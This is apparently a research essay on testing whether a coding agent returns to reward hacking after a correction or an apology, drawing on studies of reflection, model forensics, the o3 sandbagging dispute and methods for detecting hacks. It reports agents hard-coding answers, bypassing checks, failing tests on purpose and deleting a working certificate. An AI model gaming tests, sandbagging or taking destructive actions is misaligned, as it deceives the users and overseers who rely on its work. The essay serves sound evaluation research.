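The difference in return rates between no correction and a plain correction measures the effect of telling the agent the rule. It may slightly understate this effect, because an uncorrected agent can guess from the replaced function that the user disliked the old one. The difference between a plain correction and a correction with an apology measures the effect of writing the account and the apology. If the hack returns equally often in those two arms, the apology added nothing. If it returns less often in the apology arm, the agent's written promise may be helping only while it stays in the context window. The tester can check this by continuing the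 work in a new session with the promise removed.

Evidence on whether reflection reduces hacking is mixed. Zhao and colleagues prompted agents to review their work partway through a run. On one benchmark, hacking fell from 78.5% to 61.5% at one setting, but slightly higher and lower settings did not help. On another benchmark, one version of the method raised hacking from 44.1% to 64.8%. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* reports a better result with Kimi K2 Thinking, which often hard-coded answers when asked to improve another model's math performance. The model stopped hard-coding when it had to write down after every turn whether it was at risk of doing so. That repeated question named the hack, whereas an agent asked to apologize does so once, before it meets the next failing test.

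An apology could predict better conduct without causing it. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), users disputed models' claims. The models kept their original claim in 58.7% of the replies that contained an apology and 68.1% of those that didn't, so an apology was only a weak sign of a change. In *From Apology to Action* (2026), agents played games in which each could cooperate or defect. GPT-5.5 and Gemini apologized after almost all their own defections and rarely after cooperating, so their apologies reflected what they had done, but that doesn't show whether their later moves fit the apology.

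The false accusation shows how readily the agent confesses when it is innocent. The tester should accuse the agent of a fault in work it has just finished, because the ten best-performing models in the study by Mao and colleagues handled accusations about such work worse than accusations about work inherited from an earlier session. Mao and colleagues measured any damage to the work by replaying what would happen next. In one task, an agent had to keep a website's security certificate in place, and the replay made 60 connections to the site. GPT-5.6 Sol acknowledged that no replacement certificate existed, then removed the working one anyway. To check the domino function for damage, the tester can run hidden tests before and after the accusation.

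### The closest existing studies

*Clarification Is Not Correction* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to comparing an acknowledgment with the work that follows it. The researchers gave Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash ambiguous requests for writing, planning and code, then clarified what the user meant. A judge checked whether the final answer still contained traces of the wrong interpretation, such as an interface designed for a different purpose.

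On coding tasks, the models acknowledged the correction 93.5% of the time and revised their work 86.4% of the time, so in at least 7.1% of cases they acknowledged the correction without acting on it. On writing tasks, they revised their work more often (94.3%) than they acknowledged the correction (84.0%). Lin and colleagues suggest that early assumptions are harder to remove from code because they get built into its structure.

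When the models were told to discard their earlier assumptions and rebuild from the clarified request, success rose from 17.5% to 27.5%, and the measured traces of the old interpretation disappeared. The experiment was small, but it is a reason to tell an agent to delete a hacked function and start again instead of patching it. However, the study didn't test reward hacking. The models gained nothing by keeping the wrong interpretation, and nobody tested them again in the same situation later. Gemini 2.5 Pro also judged the answers, including its own.

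*Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (2026) did retest agents on the same situation, but after ordinary mistakes rather than reward hacks. When an agent simply retried tasks it had failed and got one right, it succeeded again at the next encounter 52.4% of the time, and at both of the next two 42.9% of the time. Having the agent learn a lesson from its repairs raised these figures to 76.9% and 67.3%. Failing a task again isn't the same as hacking it again, but these repairs often failed even without a temptation to hack. If an agent often returns to a hack after being corrected, it may never have had a reliable honest solution.

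### Separating forgetting, inability and an unchanged aim

Suppose the hack returns in 40% of runs after a plain correction. To find out why, the tester can make four changes, one at a time:

- Make the task solvable, for instance by supplying the correct method.
- Restate the correction just before the risky step, when the agent sees the failing test.
- Start a fresh session that has a written rule but no trace of the old hack or the apology.
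- Tell the agent that an honest report of failure is an acceptable result.

The solvable version should still give the agent a reason to cheat, which it won't if the hint makes every test pass at once. The honest solution should be certain to work but take longer to write than the hack. For example, the tester could ask for the same method in forty functions, when a table of stored answers would take one line in each.

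If the agent now aims at what the user wants and can act on it, repeats should be rare in every version. The other explanations make different predictions:

| Change | The agent forgets the correction | The agent can't solve the task | The agent still aims at passing the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task solvable but slow | Little change | Repeats nearly stop | Repeats continue where the hack saves work |
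| Correction restated at the failing test | Repeats nearly stop | Little change | Fewer open repeats, perhaps more disguised ones |
| Fresh session with a written rule | Fewer repeats while the rule is near at hand | Little change | Repeats continue, perhaps disguised |
| Honest failure accepted | Little change | Reports of failure replace repeats | Repeats continue, unless the agent mainly wants an accepted way to finish |

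The exception in the last cell matters because GPT-5 cheated far less on ImpossibleBench when it could ask for human help. A real agent may also fit more than one column.

Researchers who study why models misbehave use a similar method, which they call model incrimination or model forensics. As *Model Incrimination* describes it, the investigator reads the model's reasoning to form hypotheses about its motive, then changes the environment to test them. Nobody knows the true motive, so the investigator looks for agreement among several independent experiments. *Model Incrimination* concludes that reward hacking is strategic in frontier models but not in weaker ones.

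*If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes one such investigation. Kimi K2 Thinking had to add an automatic check for type errors to a software library and then commit a file (record it in the project's history). The library already contained many type errors, so the new check blocked the commit. In 13% of runs, Kimi bypassed the check instead of fixing the errors.

When the researchers reduced the number of errors, workarounds became steadily rarer, as expected if Kimi was avoiding tedious work. When they asked Kimi about the situation in the third person, it never recommended leaving the errors alone, so it probably hadn't misunderstood the task. They also let it choose how much of its work a reviewer would see. It didn't choose a narrow review more often after cheating, which suggests it wasn't trying to hide the workaround.

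They concluded that Kimi was taking shortcuts out of laziness, and they found no substantial evidence that it knew the user would object. They weren't confident in the second finding, because Kimi may have been confused by the choice of review or suspected a test. The domino tester could use all three methods by varying the number of functions, asking a separate copy of the model whether the table is acceptable, and letting the agent choose which files a reviewer will read.

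An agent's answer can depend heavily on how the tester asks the question. In another of these investigations, Kimi read a file containing a secret number. It called this legitimate 80% of the time when asked about its own conduct, but never when it reviewed the run as an outsider.

The researchers concluded that Kimi's hard-coding showed poor judgment and not reward hacking, because Kimi stopped when it had to assess the risk after every turn. This conclusion is easier to dispute, since an agent that was knowingly reward hacking might also stop if it had to make that assessment.

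### The dispute over o3

A similar disagreement arose over OpenAI's o3, which sometimes deliberately gave wrong answers on an arithmetic test. Before the test, o3 could read a document saying that a model scoring above 50% wouldn't be deployed. It may have wanted to avoid the consequences of a high score, or it may have thought the user wanted a low one.

*Why did my model do that* included a version of this test, with two changes meant to clarify what the user wanted without telling the model to do its best. One removed a line about deployment from the prompt and marked the passage about consequences as for developers only. The other moved that passage into a record of changes, with a note that models shouldn't see it during testing. The deliberate failures stopped in both DeepSeek R1 and o3, and the researchers concluded that confusion about the user's wishes explained them.

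A researcher who had worked on an earlier study of o3 disagreed. In that study, o3 had failed on purpose when a high score affected its deployment but not when a high score had various other consequences. The researcher argued that if o3 had just read the document as an instruction, the other consequences should have confused it too. The researcher also argued that some change to the environment can almost always make misbehavior disappear, so its disappearance proves little. The first group replied that they had designed both changes for R1 and applied them to o3 without adjustment. They withdrew their strong conclusion about o3 but stood by the one about R1.

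Part of the disputed evidence fits both explanations. In the earlier study, o3 failed on purpose less often as its instructions not to do so became more explicit. A confused model would behave this way because a clear instruction outweighs a misleading document. A model with a preference for being deployed would also behave this way if its tendency to obey the user came to outweigh that preference.

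The domino tester faces the same problem when restating the correction stops the hack. The agent may have forgotten the rule, or it may still be trying to pass the tests but obey a rule it has just read. A more useful experiment would vary whether the user's acceptance of the work depends on the failing test. An agent that aims at acceptance should store answers mainly for the tests that count, while one that mistakes a table of stored answers for a proper fix should use it in both cases.

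### Detecting the repeats

These tests work only if the tester can recognize a repeated hack. *EvilGenie* compared three ways of detecting hacks by Codex, Claude Code and Gemini CLI on 154 hard programming problems: hiding up to 30% of each problem's tests from the agent, checking whether the agent had edited the test files, and having language models judge the finished programs. People then reviewed the flagged cases.

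| Method | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden tests | 4 of the 14 programs that passed only the visible tests were honest, but too slow or wrong on an unusual input | 3 of Claude's programs used an unsound shortcut and passed every test |
| Edits to test files | Gemini deleted test files 5 times after solving the problem, apparently to tidy up | Can't detect answers stored in the program itself |
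| GPT-5 as judge | 3 false alarms in 308 programs | 2 of 12 hacks |

The shortcuts that passed the hidden tests did so because those tests came from the same collection as the visible ones and had the same weaknesses. For example, one of Claude's heuristic programs solved small inputs correctly and printed 0 for all larger ones, on the assumption that most large test cases had that answer. EvilGenie classed such programs as misaligned but not as clear reward hacks, so a tester has to decide in advance whether they count as repeats. Some hacks failed the visible tests because Claude had stored the answers to only a few of them, and a tester who examined only passing programs would have missed these hacks.

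As a judge, GPT-5 made most of its errors on problems with faulty or overly strict tests, where people might disagree too. But nobody reviewed most of the programs that no method had flagged, so the true number of misses could be higher. The programs were also short and self-contained. EvilGenie notes that METR's monitoring of more complicated tasks had a higher false alarm rate (4.6% compared with 1%), and that the judges in ImpossibleBench did much worse on large software projects.

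The domino example shows why a tester should combine these methods. In hidden tests for boards with n = 4, 5 and 6, a correct program should return 153, 571 and 2,131. Both the program with the seed table and the honest program with the wrong formula fail these tests. To tell them apart, the tester has to read the code or check the visible test for n = 3, which only the honest program fails. A judge who reads the code shouldn't see the apology or know which message the agent received, since either could influence a borderline decision.

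*The Verification Horizon* lists other behaviors to look for. An agent can change the saved outputs that tests use for comparison, mark a test to be skipped, or write code that behaves differently when it recognizes a test's file name or path. Some changes to test software have legitimate reasons, such as compatibility, so these behaviors are worth checking but don't prove that the agent has repeated the hack.

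### How many runs are enough

If the hack returns in a share r of runs, the chance of seeing no repeats in n independent runs is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest return rate still compatible with a clean result, by the usual 95% standard:

r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Runs without a repeat | 95% upper bound on the return rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |

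Three clean runs prove little. An agent that repeats the hack 60% of the time has only a 6% chance of producing them, but an agent that repeats it 10% of the time has a 73% chance. Three successful tasks in ordinary use prove even less, because the agent may not have faced a failing test in any of them.

If the judge overlooks one repeat in six, as GPT-5 did in *EvilGenie*, the upper bound on the repeat rate after 30 apparently clean runs rises from about 9.5% to 11.4%. The runs also have to be independent. Thirty runs of the domino task may provide little evidence about how the agent behaves on other programming tasks. If the tester runs each of three tasks ten times, and the agent always behaves the same way on a given task, the 30 runs amount to three independent observations.

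Showing that an apology made no difference takes many more runs. Suppose the hack returns in 15 of 30 runs after a plain correction and in 12 of 30 after a correction with an apology. The apology seems to have cut the return rate by 10 percentage points, but the 95% interval runs from a reduction of about 35 points to an increase of about 15. The tester would need roughly 190 runs for each type of correction to narrow the interval to about 10 points either way.

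The main comparison should include every run. Counting only the runs in which the agent met another failing test saves effort but can bias the result. If asking the agent for an account leads it to find the right formula more often, the runs that still reach a failing test in that arm will be the harder ones, and the apology will look less useful than it was.

### What a clean result can miss

A model may behave well because it recognizes the test. An investigator can check for this by comparing runs in which the model mentions being tested with runs in which it doesn't. In one case study in *why did my model do that*, the two groups behaved almost identically. The researchers thought the model had noticed that the situation was artificial without working out what they were measuring. This comparison can't detect a model that recognizes the test but doesn't mention it. Recognition can also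 make behavior worse. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* cites work in which Gemini models realized that a test was meant to detect a particular kind of misbehavior and deliberately produced it. Replaying a real session should arouse less suspicion than inventing one, provided the replaced function doesn't look out of place.

A correction can also make hacks harder to find without making them rarer. Suppose the true return rate is 40% with and without a correction. If the judge catches 95% of the open hacks in the uncorrected runs but only 60% of the disguised ones after a correction, the measured rates will be 38% and 24%. The correction will seem to have prevented more than a third of the repeats when it prevented none. To check for this, the tester can plant some disguised hacks among the programs and see how many the judge finds.

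An agent may also behave well only in the case that was tested. *When to Intervene?* (2026) looked at agents that had recovered from one error and then made another in the same task. They recovered from 76.0% of later errors of the same type but only 47.5% of those of a different type. Some types of error may be easier to recover from, which would explain part of this gap. But lessons from even ordinary errors seem to carry over poorly, so a tester shouldn't assume that a rule about stored answers will stop an agent from editing a test file. The test should cover other functions, projects and kinds of shortcut, and report how often hacking returns in each, because an average could hide that the hacking has only moved from one to another.
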